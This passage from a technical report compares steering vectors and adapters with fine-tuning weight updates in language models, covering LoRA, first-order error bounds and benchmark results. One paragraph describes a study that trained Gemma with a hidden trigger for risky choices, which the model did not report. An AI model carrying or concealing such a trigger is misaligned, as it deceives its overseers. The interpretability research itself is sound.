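Two tokens with different values of $x'$ can't end up with exactly the same $z$ if changing $x'$ always changes the MLP's output by a smaller amount. For the sums $x' + y$ to be equal, the difference in $y$ would have to cancel the difference in $x'$ exactly. The two differences would then have the same length, which the condition rules out. Under this condition, the block's output determines $x'$, and with it everything the MLP computes.

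A longer residual stream makes this condition easier to meet, because a given change in $x'$ affects the MLP less. But in the two-token example, it also raised the error of the best linear copy from 20% to 36%. So the block's output can contain enough information to reproduce an MLP update even when a linear adapter is worse at extracting it.

An adapter could avoid this problem by projecting the two terms separately, as in $\delta = U(D_1x' + D_2y)$. This is a post-MLP adapter when $D_1 = 0$ and a post-block adapter when $D_1 = D_2$, so it can match any linear adapter of the same rank at either point. At rank 8 in a model with 2,048 dimensions, it would need 49,152 parameters per block, compared with 32,768 for either of those adapters.

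## When is one fixed vector enough?

Adding a fixed vector $v$ to the MLP's output is the same as giving the down projection a bias, since $W_d\,m$ becomes $W_d\,m + v$. Adding $v$ to the MLP's input instead gives the gate projection a bias of $W_g v$ and the up projection a bias of $W_u v$. With the sizes used so far, two independently chosen biases would have 16,384 entries in total, but $v$ has only 2,048, so it can't produce most pairs of biases.

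*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) compares steering vectors to BitFit, an older method that trains only bias terms, such as the one on the MLP's output projection. BitFit often matched full fine-tuning on language tasks but sometimes fell short on tasks that needed more generalisation.

A model without biases can still learn a nearly constant effect. The rank-one update $\delta W_d = v w^\top$ adds $v$ scaled by $w^\top m$, so it acts as a fixed vector if $w^\top m$ is close to 1 for every token. This can happen if some combination of hidden units hardly varies across tokens.

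### The mean and the variation

Let $e_i$ be the change that a weight update makes to the MLP's output at token $i$, and let $\bar e$ be the average of these changes over $n$ tokens. For any fixed vector $v$ at the output,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lVert e_i - v \rVert^2 = \lVert \bar e - v \rVert^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lVert e_i - \bar e \rVert^2.$$

The best choice is therefore $v = \bar e$, which removes the first term and leaves the second. As a share of the total squared change, the part that the best vector misses is

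$$\rho = 1 - \frac{\lVert \bar e \rVert^2}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lVert e_i \rVert^2}.$$

An update whose effect is the same everywhere has $\rho = 0$, and one whose effects cancel on average has $\rho = 1$. *Learn the Effects, Not the Examples* (2026) derives the same best vector for attention, where a bias-only patch should equal the average change in attention's output. Contrastive Activation Addition, a common method for computing steering vectors, also uses this kind of average.

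The table below shows how the two updates in the running example change the second coordinate of the output at the inputs $(1, 1)$, $(1, -1)$, $(-1, 1)$ and $(-2, 1)$. The last two columns give the share of the squared change that the best fixed vector does not reproduce. For the vector before the MLP, these columns cover only small branch-only edits.

| | Changes at the four inputs | Missed by a vector at the output | Missed by a vector before the MLP |
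|---|---|---|---|
| Update A | 0.1, 0.1, 0, 0 | 50% | 83% |
| Update B | 0.1, 0, −0.1, −0.2 | 83% | 78% |

The vector before the MLP does slightly better on Update B because the ReLU blocks it at $(1, -1)$, where that update has no effect. It does worse on Update A because that update does have an effect there. A fixed vector before the MLP thus makes a change that varies from token to token, but the existing weights determine how.

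Neither result is good, and a richer adapter does much better on both updates. *Overcoming Limitations of Steering Vectors with Low-Rank Representation Steering* shows something similar on a toy classification task where adding a fixed vector fails, but adding a vector that depends linearly on the activations works better.

Researchers often report cosine similarities between the changes instead of $\rho$. If all the changes have the same length and there are many tokens, $\rho$ is about 1 minus the average cosine similarity between pairs, so an average of 0.8 means that a fixed vector misses about 20%. This approximation fails if the lengths differ or if researchers take the absolute values of the similarities. For example, the changes $(0, 0.1)$ and $(0, -0.1)$ have an absolute cosine similarity of 1, but their mean is zero, so a fixed vector misses everything.

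### A fixed direction is not a fixed vector

*Steering as Implicit Low-Rank Finetuning*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, examines when fine-tuning shifts the residual stream the way steering does. It analyzes linear attention, not the MLP. Linear attention is a simplified form of attention that omits the softmax, which normally turns attention scores into positive weights that sum to 1.

With one attention head, token $i$ compares its query $q_i = W_q x_i$ with the key $k_j = W_k x_j$ of each token $j$ in the context, where $x_i$ and $x_j$ now stand for the vectors that attention receives. The output is

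$$a_i = W_o \sum_j (q_i^\top k_j)\,W_v x_j.$$

The value and output matrices, $W_v$ and $W_o$, determine what attention writes, while the query and key matrices determine which tokens it takes information from. The workshop paper proves that rank-one updates to the value or output matrix shift the residual stream along a single direction, whatever the data. Rank-one updates to the query or key matrix shift it in directions that depend on the context.

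We can see why by substituting $uw^\top$ for the change in each matrix in turn. With $C = \sum_j x_j x_j^\top$, the changes in $a_i$ are exactly:

| Updated matrix | Direction of the change | Strength of the change |
|---|---|---|
| $W_o$ | $u$ | $w^\top \sum_j (q_i^\top k_j)\,W_v x_j$ |
| $W_v$ | $W_o u$ | $\sum_j (q_i^\top k_j)(w^\top x_j)$ |
| $W_q$ | $W_o W_v\,C\,W_k^\top u$ | $w^\top x_i$ |
| $W_k$ | $W_o W_v\,C\,w$ | $q_i^\top u$ |

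The first two directions contain only weights, while the other two contain $C$, which sums over the context. If all the contexts in a dataset give roughly the same $C$ up to scale, query and key updates will also look like steering along a fixed direction. This agrees with the paper's conclusion that the resemblance depends on the input distribution.

In its experiments, value and output updates produced shifts of exactly rank one. The shifts from query and key updates were less concentrated in one direction, and these updates had to be larger to have a comparable effect on behaviour. When all the attention matrices were trainable, the query and key updates contributed meaningfully, and their effect did not simply add to that of the value and output updates.

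Real attention has a softmax and several heads. An update to $W_o$ still writes along $u$, because $W_o$ is the last step. An update to $W_v$ doesn't have to keep one direction, since each head attends to different tokens and can scale its part of $u$ differently. For queries and keys, *MetaSteer* writes out the change in a softmax attention score as

$$\Delta q_i^\top k_j + q_i^\top \Delta k_j + \Delta q_i^\top \Delta k_j,$$

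divided by the usual scaling constant. Every term depends on the tokens, so a fixed weight update gives a different change in attention for each context.

The MLP has a similar division. A rank-one update $\delta W_d = uw^\top$ changes the output by $u\,(w^\top m)$, which always points along $u$ or directly against it. Like $W_o$, the down projection is the last step of its sublayer. A rank-one update $\delta W_u = uw^\top$ instead gives

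$$W_d\,[\phi(a_g) \odot u]\,(w^\top h),$$

whose direction depends on which hidden units the gate has opened. The first-order change from a rank-one update to $W_g$ also varies in direction, because it contains $\phi'(a_g) \odot a_u$ in place of $\phi(a_g)$.

Even for the down projection, the strength $w^\top m$ varies. If it has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ over the tokens, the best fixed vector is $\mu u$ and it misses

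$$\rho = \frac{\sigma^2}{\mu^2 + \sigma^2}.$$

The missed share is 10% when $\sigma$ is a third of $\mu$ and 50% when the two are equal. When the mean is zero, no fixed vector helps, although a rank-one linear adapter may still reproduce the update well.

### LoRA updates that behave like vectors

Trained updates are sometimes simpler than they need to be. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) studies fine-tuned models that generalise surprisingly far. One model learns to choose risky options and can then describe itself as risk-seeking. Another learns distances from "City 12345" to other places and can then identify the city. A third learns the outputs of a function with a random name and can then describe the function.

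With rank-64 LoRA on the MLPs of Gemma 3 12B, training only the down projection of one well-chosen layer worked as well as training all the MLP matrices in every layer, or better. For each task, the vector that the single-layer LoRA added was recorded at each of 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Almost all pairs of these vectors had an absolute cosine similarity close to 1.

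A rank-64 update could have used 64 directions, so the finding that this one used about one is meaningful. But absolute cosine similarity ignores length and sign, so the measurement shows that the direction is nearly fixed without showing whether the vector's length or sign varies. Wang and colleagues also say that the LoRA may add its vector conditionally.

One test used a fixed vector extracted from the LoRA, with either the main direction of the LoRA's outputs or their average direction, and an average strength. On the function $f(x) = 3x + 2$, the extracted vectors matched the LoRA in early layers, but gave more variable results and generalised worse. So most of the useful effect was in the mean of the LoRA's outputs, but variation around it may also have contributed.

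Vectors trained from scratch did as well as the LoRA or better on the tests for risk, cities and functions. This is a match in task scores, the weakest of the four standards. The vectors themselves often differed. For the functions, retraining from another random start gave vectors with fairly low cosine similarity to the first, so they can't all equal the mean effect of one weight update.

These vectors were also not strictly biases, because Wang and colleagues added them only at certain tokens. They added them to the MLP's output, before Gemma's extra normalisation, at the last token for the risk task and at the code names for the other tasks. Choosing the tokens by hand supplies some of the variation that a fixed vector lacks, whereas a weight update would have to learn where to act.

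It isn't clear how common such simple updates are. *Unsupervised discovery of steering vectors*, an informal experiment, trained 48 rank-2 LoRAs, one per layer, to make a model give unusual answers. About 25% could each be replaced by an interpretable vector, while some others produced a clear behaviour but did not reduce to a vector. *Causal-Steer* also derives steering from activations with and without a LoRA.

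*Learn the Effects, Not the Examples* gives a more direct comparison, again for attention. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, its learned weight patch replaces the examples in a prompt. After all the patch's singular directions were removed, the cosine similarity between what remained and the best fixed vector averaged 0.636 over 12 classification tasks and all layers. We shouldn't expect a value of 1, because in a fit with both a constant and a linear part, the linear part can supply some of the average change. The paper concludes that the singular directions refine the fixed vector according to the input.

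### The mean effect of narrow fine-tuning

If an update has a large mean effect, the effect should show up even on text unrelated to the training data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) tests this on 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Each had learned something narrow, such as false facts about baking or bad medical advice.

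One study ran each fine-tuned model and its original version on 10,000 pieces of ordinary text and averaged the difference between their hidden states at each of the first five tokens. It measured the hidden states at the output of the middle layer, so the intervention point is post-block and the vector is the mean of the oracle. Adding a scaled-up version of this vector to the fine-tuned model made it write text like its training data, even in answer to unrelated requests. An automated investigator that received results from these vectors identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. Without those results, it identified the purpose for 39%, even with ten times as many questions.

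This experiment doesn't meet any of the four standards, and Minder and colleagues didn't intend it to. They steered the fine-tuned model instead of the base model, at the greatest strength that kept the text coherent. The results show that the mean effect exists and carries information about the training, but not how much of the whole effect it accounts for.

A second experiment is closer to that question. It used three small models trained on false facts and replaced the component of the fine-tuned hidden state along the mean vector with the base model's value. The models then predicted their training data worse, while doing the same along a comparable random direction made almost no difference. On unrelated text, two of the three models improved, which suggests that the constant shift was a kind of overfitting. The third, Gemma 3 1B, got slightly worse, but random directions had a similar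 effect in that model.

The replacement removes everything along that direction, including any variation in strength from token to token. It therefore shows that the direction matters, but not that a constant amount of it would be enough.

The mean also depends on the training data. When all the examples share a subject, a model can reduce its loss by encoding that subject all the time. Mixing in ordinary text removes this advantage. Adding one ordinary text for every ten training texts weakened the traces considerably, and adding two for every training text brought the steering results close to the baseline. In Llama 3.2 1B, the traces fell to the baseline at the one-to-ten ratio, but the model also learned the false facts less well. Broad chat training left little or no trace. A fixed vector should therefore be a better substitute for narrow fine-tuning than for training that teaches a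 model to behave differently in different situations.

The improvement on unrelated text after the replacement also shows that a constant shift makes the model worse on text where the shift isn't needed. Xu and colleagues report a related trade-off for both weight updates and steering, in which stronger control moves a model further towards the target concept but makes its output less coherent and less useful for the task.

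### Vectors trained by reinforcement learning

Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, tested fixed vectors on mathematical reasoning, which seems a hard test because each step of a solution needs something different. They trained one vector at the end of every layer and left all the weights unchanged. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several solutions and training makes the correct ones more likely. For comparison, they trained the full model and rank-4 LoRAs the same way.

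The table shows accuracy in per cent when training and test problems came from the same collection. GSM8K contains school-level word problems, and MATH contains competition problems.

| Model | Problems | Base | Full fine-tuning | Vectors | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSM8K | 0.6 | 78.9 | 73.8 | 76.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | GSM8K | 29.3 | 86.5 | 79.9 | 85.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 1.1 | 76.5 | 70.4 | 74.2 |
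| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GSM8K | 66.0 | 87.2 | 87.2 | 85.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MATH | 1.5 | 44.5 | 51.4 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH | 28.7 | 70.4 | 65.3 | 69.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH | 0.8 | 27.4 | 22.1 | 24.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH | 32.5 | 52.4 | 50.8 | 50.4 |

They also tested each model on the other collection, which makes 16 comparisons in all. On average, the vectors scored 1.5 points below full fine-tuning and LoRA scored 0.7 points above it. The vectors fell short in ten comparisons. LoRA came closer than the vectors in nine of those ten but reached the score of full fine-tuning in only two, although Sinii and colleagues say that it always closes the remaining gap. LoRA's advantage over the vectors is what we would expect if the variation over tokens mattered, but LoRA also has more parameters and acts inside the layers.

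The published version reports that the vectors add only about 0.0016% to the parameters of an 8-billion-parameter model. *Think small*, by Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues, summarises later results on seven models and six mathematical benchmarks, where the average scores of steering and full fine-tuning differed by at most 2.4 points.

All these results meet only the task-score standard. The base model scored 0.6% on school problems, which suggests that it often failed to put its answer in the required box. A fixed vector might correct that without improving the model's mathematics.

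Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, trained a vector at just one layer's output at a time, which makes its effect easier to trace. The scores are averages over six mathematical benchmarks:

| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, sampling its words at random | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| Base model, always taking the likeliest word | 24.8 | 21.5 |
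| One vector (layer 14 in Qwen, layer 9 in Llama) | 40.0 | 24.7 |
| A vector at every layer | 42.9 | 25.8 |
| Full fine-tuning | 43.8 | 26.4 |

The trained models generated text by sampling, so the first row is their starting point. Turning off sampling alone gives the base model more than a third of the full gain in Qwen and two thirds in Llama. Part of what steering and fine-tuning have in common may therefore be that both make the model's output less random.

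The last layer's vector in Qwen mainly makes the model more likely to begin its answer with the word "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, without the vector, raised the base model's score by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the gain from the vector.

### What later layers do to a fixed vector

Adding a fixed vector shifts every token equally at the point where it is added, but the computation after that is nonlinear, so the effect can vary between tokens. Sinii and colleagues measured how quickly this happens. One layer later in Qwen, the shifts at different tokens still had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their average. The similarity fell further in later layers, though never below 0.3, and rose again near the end of the model.

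This is how a fixed vector can produce conditional behaviour. In another of their experiments, Wang and colleagues trained Gemma to make risky choices when the prompt contained a trigger and safe choices otherwise. A vector added at the last token, whether or not the trigger was there, learned this almost perfectly on new examples of the same type. (Neither the vector nor LoRA led the model to report that it had such a trigger, which was the actual test.)

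Their explanation is that the vector changes the last token's queries in later layers so that they match the trigger's keys. Attention then brings in information about risk only when the trigger is present. Restoring the base model's queries in all layers stopped the trigger from working. They call this evidence preliminary, but it shows why $\rho$ at one block isn't enough to tell whether a vector will work for a task, because the vector may miss most of an update's effect at that block and still lead to the same answers.

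In a rare comparison of two intervention points, a fixed vector in Qwen's last block worked better before the MLP than at the block's output. The vector trained on the residual stream between attention and the MLP (an attention-output edit, in this report's terms) scored 38.8. A vector of the same size trained at the block's output, where only the final conversion into word probabilities remains, scored 29.4. The advantage should be smaller in earlier blocks, where later MLPs still process a vector at the block's output.

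## How far does the first-order match hold?

The first-order formulas for edits and weight updates leave out terms that shrink with the square of the change. Changes made by fine-tuning aren't necessarily small, so those terms could matter in practice. Adila and colleagues find that linear adapters are largely sufficient and take this as support for their first-order analysis, but "linear" means something different for the adapters than it does for the analysis.

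### Two meanings of "linear"

In a first-order analysis, "linear" means that the shift in the hidden state is proportional to the weight update, so doubling the update doubles the shift. In "linear adapter", it means that the edit depends linearly on the hidden state the adapter reads. A network can be linear in either sense without being linear in the other.

Multiplying Update A from the running example by any number $s$ multiplies its effect by $s$, because the MLP's output is linear in $W_{\text{out}}$. The first-order match is therefore exact for any size of update. Reproducing the update still requires a nonlinear adapter, because its effect is $0.1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1)$, which no linear adapter can compute from the block's output.

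The reverse case needs only a one-dimensional MLP with no activation function, which multiplies its input by two weights, both equal to 1. If fine-tuning raises both weights to $1 + s$, the output changes by

$$(1+s)^2h - h = (2s + s^2)\,h.$$

For any fixed $s$, the change is a linear function of $h$, so a linear adapter can copy it exactly. But the change is not proportional to $s$. At $s = 1$ the true change is $3h$, while the first-order formula gives $2h$.

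A gated MLP has the same kind of cross term, plus one from the curve of the activation function. If $s$ multiplies all three weight updates, the second-order part of the change in $y$ is

$$s^2\Big[\delta W_d\,m_1 + W_d\big(\phi'(a_g)\odot\delta a_g\odot\delta a_u + \tfrac12\,\phi''(a_g)\odot a_u\odot\delta a_g\odot\delta a_g\big)\Big],$$

where $\delta a_g = \delta W_g h$, $\delta a_u = \delta W_u h$, and $m_1$ is the first-order change in the hidden vector. Every term vanishes if fine-tuning changes only $W_d$ or only $W_u$. Within one MLP, then, the first-order formula fails only when fine-tuning changes the gate projection or changes several matrices at once. Later blocks add their own nonlinearity in every case.

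### Does fine-tuning stay close to linear in the weights?

Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, tested the first meaning on RoBERTa, an older language model with 125 million parameters. They trained it with LoRA and compared it with a linearised model, which replaces the network with its first-order expansion around the starting parameters. They also varied a penalty, $\lambda$, that pulls the parameters towards their starting values. The tasks included judging whether sentences are grammatical (CoLA) and whether film reviews are positive (SST-2).

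| | CoLA, no penalty | CoLA, $\lambda = 10$ | SST-2, no penalty | SST-2, $\lambda = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance the parameters moved | 0.96 | 0.35 | 2.52 | 0.34 |
| Difference in output from the linearised model | 1.47 | 1.12 | 2.79 | 2.30 |
| KL divergence from the linearised model | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Accuracy (%) | 79.7 | 79.6 | 91.6 | 91.2 |

The penalty brought the two models closer with almost no loss of accuracy, which Rahimi Afzal and colleagues count as support for their method, but the improvement is small. On SST-2, the parameters moved about 7.5 times less with the penalty, so an error proportional to the square of that change should have fallen to about a fiftieth of its size, but the difference in output fell by only 17%.

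This comparison probably understates how well a first-order formula works for weight updates. The linearised model follows its own training path, so its difference from the fine-tuned model includes any divergence between their paths. The expansion is also in LoRA's two matrices, $B$ and $A$, rather than in their product. Even a network that responded in exact proportion to $\delta W = BA$ would not be linear in $B$ and $A$ jointly. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues claim only that fine-tuning can stay in the linear range with the right penalty, and they cite earlier results in which it did not.

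*Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) gives more encouraging evidence from language models. It examines the neural tangent kernel, a table that compares how the model's outputs on different examples respond to small weight changes. This table would stay constant during training if the network were exactly linear in its weights. Fine-tuning changed the table's overall size, but its cosine similarity with the starting table stayed above 0.99, so fine-tuning mostly rescaled the pattern of responses. This still isn't a first-order match, because the change in size means the outputs did not change in proportion to the weights.

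A more direct test would be to apply half of a trained weight update and check whether each hidden state moves half as far in the same direction.

### Turning a LoRA update into a steering vector

In *First-Order Steering*, Kunda and colleagues use the derivative of the hidden state as a practical method. Their aim is to combine several behaviours in one model, so they start with a separate LoRA update $\Delta W_k$ for each behaviour. They multiply each update by a strength $s_k$, where 0 leaves the model unchanged and 1 applies the full update. The steering vector for each behaviour is the averaged derivative described earlier, taken at a chosen layer over $M$ inputs from ordinary user conversations:

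$$v_k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{\partial g}{\partial s_k}(x_m, 0).$$

When the model generates text, they add $\sum_k s_k v_k$ to the hidden state $g$.

Kunda and colleagues bound the errors that the first-order expansion and the averaging introduce. With several behaviours, the expansion bound given earlier replaces the single second derivative with the Hessian of each coordinate of $g$, which is the table of that coordinate's second derivatives with respect to the strengths. The diagonal entries measure how far the response to one behaviour's update departs from a straight line, and the other entries measure how much one behaviour's effect depends on the strength of another. If the Hessian is zero, the edits for each input add up exactly.

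The averaging error has a different bound. Let $J(x)$ be the table of derivatives for input $x$ and $\bar J$ its average, whose columns are the vectors $v_k$. Then

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\lVert J(x_m) - \bar J\rVert_F^2 \le \frac{L^2Q^2}{2}.$$

$L$ is the largest distance between two inputs in the dataset, and $Q$ is the fastest rate at which the derivatives change as the input changes. No two inputs can therefore have derivatives more than $QL$ apart. The proof combines this bound with the fact that the average squared distance from a mean is half the average squared distance between pairs.

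Only the first bound includes the update strengths. Weaker updates don't reduce the averaging error as a share of the edit, as the earlier example of Update B showed.

Both bounds assume smooth derivatives. For Update B at $(1, -1)$ and $(1, 1)$, the average squared error of the derivative is 0.25, but the derivative jumps when the ReLU switches on, so $Q$ is infinite and the bound gives no information.

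### How much steering loses compared with the weights

Kunda and colleagues tested three styles of writing: answering through an elaborate analogy, answering in bullet points, and using archaic, showy language. They trained rank-8 LoRA updates for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-4-E2B, then tried every combination of the three styles. For each model and steering method, they generated 800 outputs, 100 for each of the eight combinations (including the one with no style). They used trained classifiers to check whether each output showed the requested styles.

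In the main comparison, every method steered at a single layer. First-order steering reached an average adherence of 42.6% when the researchers simply added the LoRA updates together (task arithmetic), and 46.4% when they used their own merging procedure, HeRD-Merging. The best other method, Linear-AcT, which adjusts each coordinate with a fitted linear map, reached 30.3%.

HeRD-Merging adds small corrections that apply only when two or more styles are active. The corrections are trained to make the merged model behave like a blend of the separate models, and the strength of each is then chosen with a penalty on the curvature and input dependence that appear in the bounds. With only one style active, HeRD-Merging is the same as task arithmetic, so its 3.8-point advantage must come from combinations of styles. The improvement is consistent with the theory that lower curvature helps, but the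 corrections also improved the merged weights themselves, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of curvature.

The merged weights had much higher adherence than any steering method, at 79.9% for HeRD-Merging and 78.2% for task arithmetic. These figures aren't directly comparable with the steering results, because the merged updates covered every layer. In an appendix, Kunda and colleagues also steer at every layer. The table gives average adherence in per cent, with HeRD-Merging in the last three columns.

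| Model | Best other steering method, one layer | First-order steering, one layer | First-order steering, all layers | Merged weights, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 25.4 | 64.7 | 81.2 | 92.4 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 39.2 | 42.5 | 35.4 | 78.9 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 31.3 | 32.0 | 34.3 | 68.5 |

Steering at every layer closed more than half of the remaining gap in Qwen, but it made little difference in Gemma and worsened the results in Mistral. The average over the three models was 50.3%, nearly 30 points below the merged weights, so the number of layers explains only a small part of the difference. The lead over other steering methods also comes mostly from Qwen. In Gemma it is 0.7 points, well within the sampling error.

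The analogy task shows the failure most clearly. With merged weights, Mistral used an analogy in 76.0% of the outputs that should have had one, compared with only 0.3% with first-order steering at every layer. The drop was smaller for bullet points, from 93.8% to 64.7%. A constant steering vector may be enough to favour a format, whereas a long analogy has to suit the question and needs different words at each step. That would suggest that the averaging error is responsible, but curvature could produce the same pattern.

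Running the method without averaging would help separate the averaging error from the error in the first-order expansion. The edit would then be the exact derivative for each input, which takes too much compute for everyday use but is feasible in an experiment. If adherence rose close to that of the merged weights, averaging would be the main problem, and a linear adapter fitted to the derivatives might recover some of the lost adherence. If adherence stayed low, the first-order expansion would be inaccurate at full strength.

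Steering at many layers creates a further difficulty because Kunda and colleagues calculate the vectors from the unchanged model's hidden states, but the first edit changes the inputs to later layers. They estimate that, on average, about 7 layers in Qwen, 11 in Mistral and 20 in Gemma carry most of the vectors' total squared length. Steered Qwen, whose vectors were concentrated in the fewest layers, came closest to matching its merged-weight version, but three models are too few to establish a pattern. The LoRA updates changed attention as well as the MLPs, so the results don't measure the first-order match for MLP updates alone.

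### How errors pass through later layers

Suppose an edit leaves the hidden state a distance $\epsilon$ from that of the fine-tuned model. The next sublayer begins with normalisation. In an appendix, Adila and colleagues prove that after layer normalisation the distance is at most

$$\frac{\epsilon}{\tau},$$

where $\tau$ is the smaller of the two hidden states' standard deviations, taken over the vector's coordinates. If $\tau$ is 10, an error of length 1 shrinks to at most 0.1. If $\tau$ is 0.5, it can grow to 2. Layer normalisation subtracts the vector's mean before rescaling it. For RMSNorm, which skips that step, the same argument works with the root mean square in place of the standard deviation, leaving aside the trained scales.

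The error then passes through the MLP. Let $\lVert W\rVert$ be the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector, and suppose that each of the three MLP matrices differs between the two models by at most $\omega$ in this sense. For a gate that uses the sigmoid function, Adila and colleagues' result implies that the block outputs differ by at most

$$\underbrace{\epsilon}_{\text{skip}} + \underbrace{\frac{\lVert W_d\rVert\lVert W_u\rVert\,\epsilon}{\tau}\Big(\frac{\sqrt d}{4}\lVert W_g\rVert + 1\Big)}_{\text{response to the error}} + \underbrace{\sqrt d\,\omega\Big(\frac{\sqrt d}{4}\lVert W_d\rVert\lVert W_u\rVert + \lVert W_d\rVert + \lVert W_u'\rVert\Big)}_{\text{different weights}}.$$

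Here $W_u'$ is the up projection of the second model. The paper's final formula has an extra factor of $\sqrt d$ on this last term, which doesn't follow from the line before it. The skip connection carries the old error forward unchanged, the MLP amplifies it, and the difference in weights adds a new error. An adapter at the end of the block has to cancel as much of the total as it can. The remainder becomes $\epsilon$ for the next block.

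For a sense of scale, suppose $d = 2{,}048$, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\omega = 0.01$, and that no matrix stretches a vector, so every norm is 1.

| | $\tau = 1$ | $\tau = 10$ |
|---|---|---|
| Carried by the skip connection | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Response to the error | 1.23 | 0.12 |
| Different weights | 6.03 | 6.03 |
| Largest possible error after the block | 7.36 | 6.25 |

The difference in weights dominates because part of its term grows with $d$, while the response to the old error grows only with $\sqrt d$. Adila and Cooper conclude from this that an adapter needs to be most expressive at the layers where fine-tuning changed the weights most. They also note that standard deviations in most models are fairly large, which favours the right-hand column.

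These worst-case bounds soon become useless as predictions. Even with $\tau = 10$ and a perfect adapter that cancels the effect of different weights, the old error can grow by a factor of 2.23 per block, or about 380,000 over 16 blocks. To grow this much, the error would have to point in the direction that every matrix amplifies most, at every block, with no cancellation. The example's other assumptions keep the bound low. Real matrices can have norms above 1, and Llama's SiLU has a steeper maximum slope than the sigmoid and no upper limit, so its bound is looser. The bound for attention also grows with the number of tokens, since errors at other tokens can reach the current one.

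Measured errors grow far less. *Chaos in reason* (2026) adds small perturbations around a token's vector in a language model and tracks their size through the layers. The perturbations grew quickly in the first few layers, levelled off in the middle and shrank in the last layers. In the middle layers, their size was proportional to their initial size raised to the power $0.993 \pm 0.007$. A power of 1 would mean that doubling the initial perturbation doubles its later effect, so the response was very nearly linear over the range tested. This is good evidence for treating small activation edits to first order, but it covers only the size of the effect, not its direction, and trained edits may be larger than the perturbations tested.

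The direction of an error also matters. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) compares perturbations that rotate a hidden state with perturbations that only change its length. Both kinds began with a length of 5.0, but by the final layer the rotating ones had grown to 123.8 and the others to 38.9. The paper attributes part of the difference to normalisation, which absorbs changes in length. A good adapter should therefore get the direction of the hidden state right even if this makes its length less accurate, whereas an ordinary squared-error fit doesn't favour direction over length.

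### Why a linear adapter can succeed where a linear fit fails

Adila and Cooper's best linear fit to the oracle edits matched the fine-tuned model's predictions no better than ReFT did, so the part of the oracle edits that a linear map misses affects the predictions.

Adila and colleagues (2026) seem to have found the opposite. They trained linear and nonlinear adapters at the block outputs of four Qwen3 models (0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters) and compared them on Winogrande at several ranks. In the three larger models, the two kinds of adapter had similar accuracy, and a higher rank made little difference. The smallest model did worse and gave less consistent results at higher ranks, perhaps because the adapters had more parameters than it could use well.

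These results are compatible because KL divergence and accuracy measure different things. If the fine-tuned model gives the right answer a probability of 95% and the wrong one 5%, while the edited model gives them 60% and 40%, both models choose the right answer even though the KL divergence from the first distribution to the second is large, at about 0.33. If one model instead gives the two answers 51% and 49% and the other gives them 49% and 51%, the divergence is only about 0.0008, but the models choose different answers.

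Like ReFT, the Qwen3 adapters were trained on the task itself and didn't have to copy the fine-tuned model's hidden states. Training all the adapters together also lets later ones compensate for errors left by earlier ones, which isn't possible when each layer is fitted separately. A task can also have many solutions. Sinii and colleagues found that vectors trained at different layers of one model gave similar scores on mathematics, although the shift caused by an early vector was nearly perpendicular to the vectors trained at later layers.

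Similar accuracy doesn't show that the right edit is linear, either. Both kinds of adapter could fall short of the oracle by the same amount. Training could also have made the nonlinear adapters almost linear. SiLU is close to $a/2$ for inputs $a$ near zero, so an adapter $U\phi(Dh)$ with a small $D$ and a large $U$ behaves much like a linear one.

The Qwen3 test therefore supports linear adapters as a practical choice, at least on this task, but it doesn't support the first-order analysis. A linear adapter at the block's output can make an edit of any size, and its success doesn't require the network to respond in proportion to a weight update.

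The choice of task matters too. In their earlier experiments, Adila and Cooper found that linear adapters did better than nonlinear ones in models with about 1 billion parameters. At 4 billion, nonlinear adapters usually did better, and the exception they name is Winogrande, the task in the Qwen3 test. The 2026 paper also compares the two adapter types on harder training problems. After instruction tuning, Llama 3.1 8B had a win rate against GPT-4 Turbo of 11.3% with nonlinear adapters and 11.0% with linear ones. After reinforcement learning on school mathematics, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 84.7% with nonlinear adapters and 84.3% with linear ones. Nonlinear adapters did better in both comparisons, but the differences are smaller than the reported uncertainties.

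## How close do trained edits come to full fine-tuning?

Adila and colleagues tested post-block editing by putting an adapter at the end of every block and training the adapters together on each task's examples, with no oracle to copy. Training about 0.04% of the parameters this way brought average accuracy within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning on the same model. The version of the abstract on the ICML website gives the range as 0.4 to 1.5 points.

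### The benchmark

The experiment used Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 3 1B, Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B, each trained separately on six tasks. BoolQ contains true-or-false questions about a passage, Winogrande involves choosing which of two candidates fits a sentence, and ARC-Challenge contains multiple-choice science questions. GSM8K and AQuA both contain math problems, but only AQuA is multiple-choice. In ListOps, the model must find the value of a long nested expression made of lists.

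LoRA, ReFT and the linear post-block adapters all had rank 8. At that rank, LoRA trains roughly ten times as many parameters as the other two. Adila and colleagues let LoRA use more parameters because its accuracy fell sharply at lower ranks. They also compared two much smaller steering methods, LoFiT and JoLA, with two small versions of their own method: a rank-1 adapter and a single fixed vector for each block.

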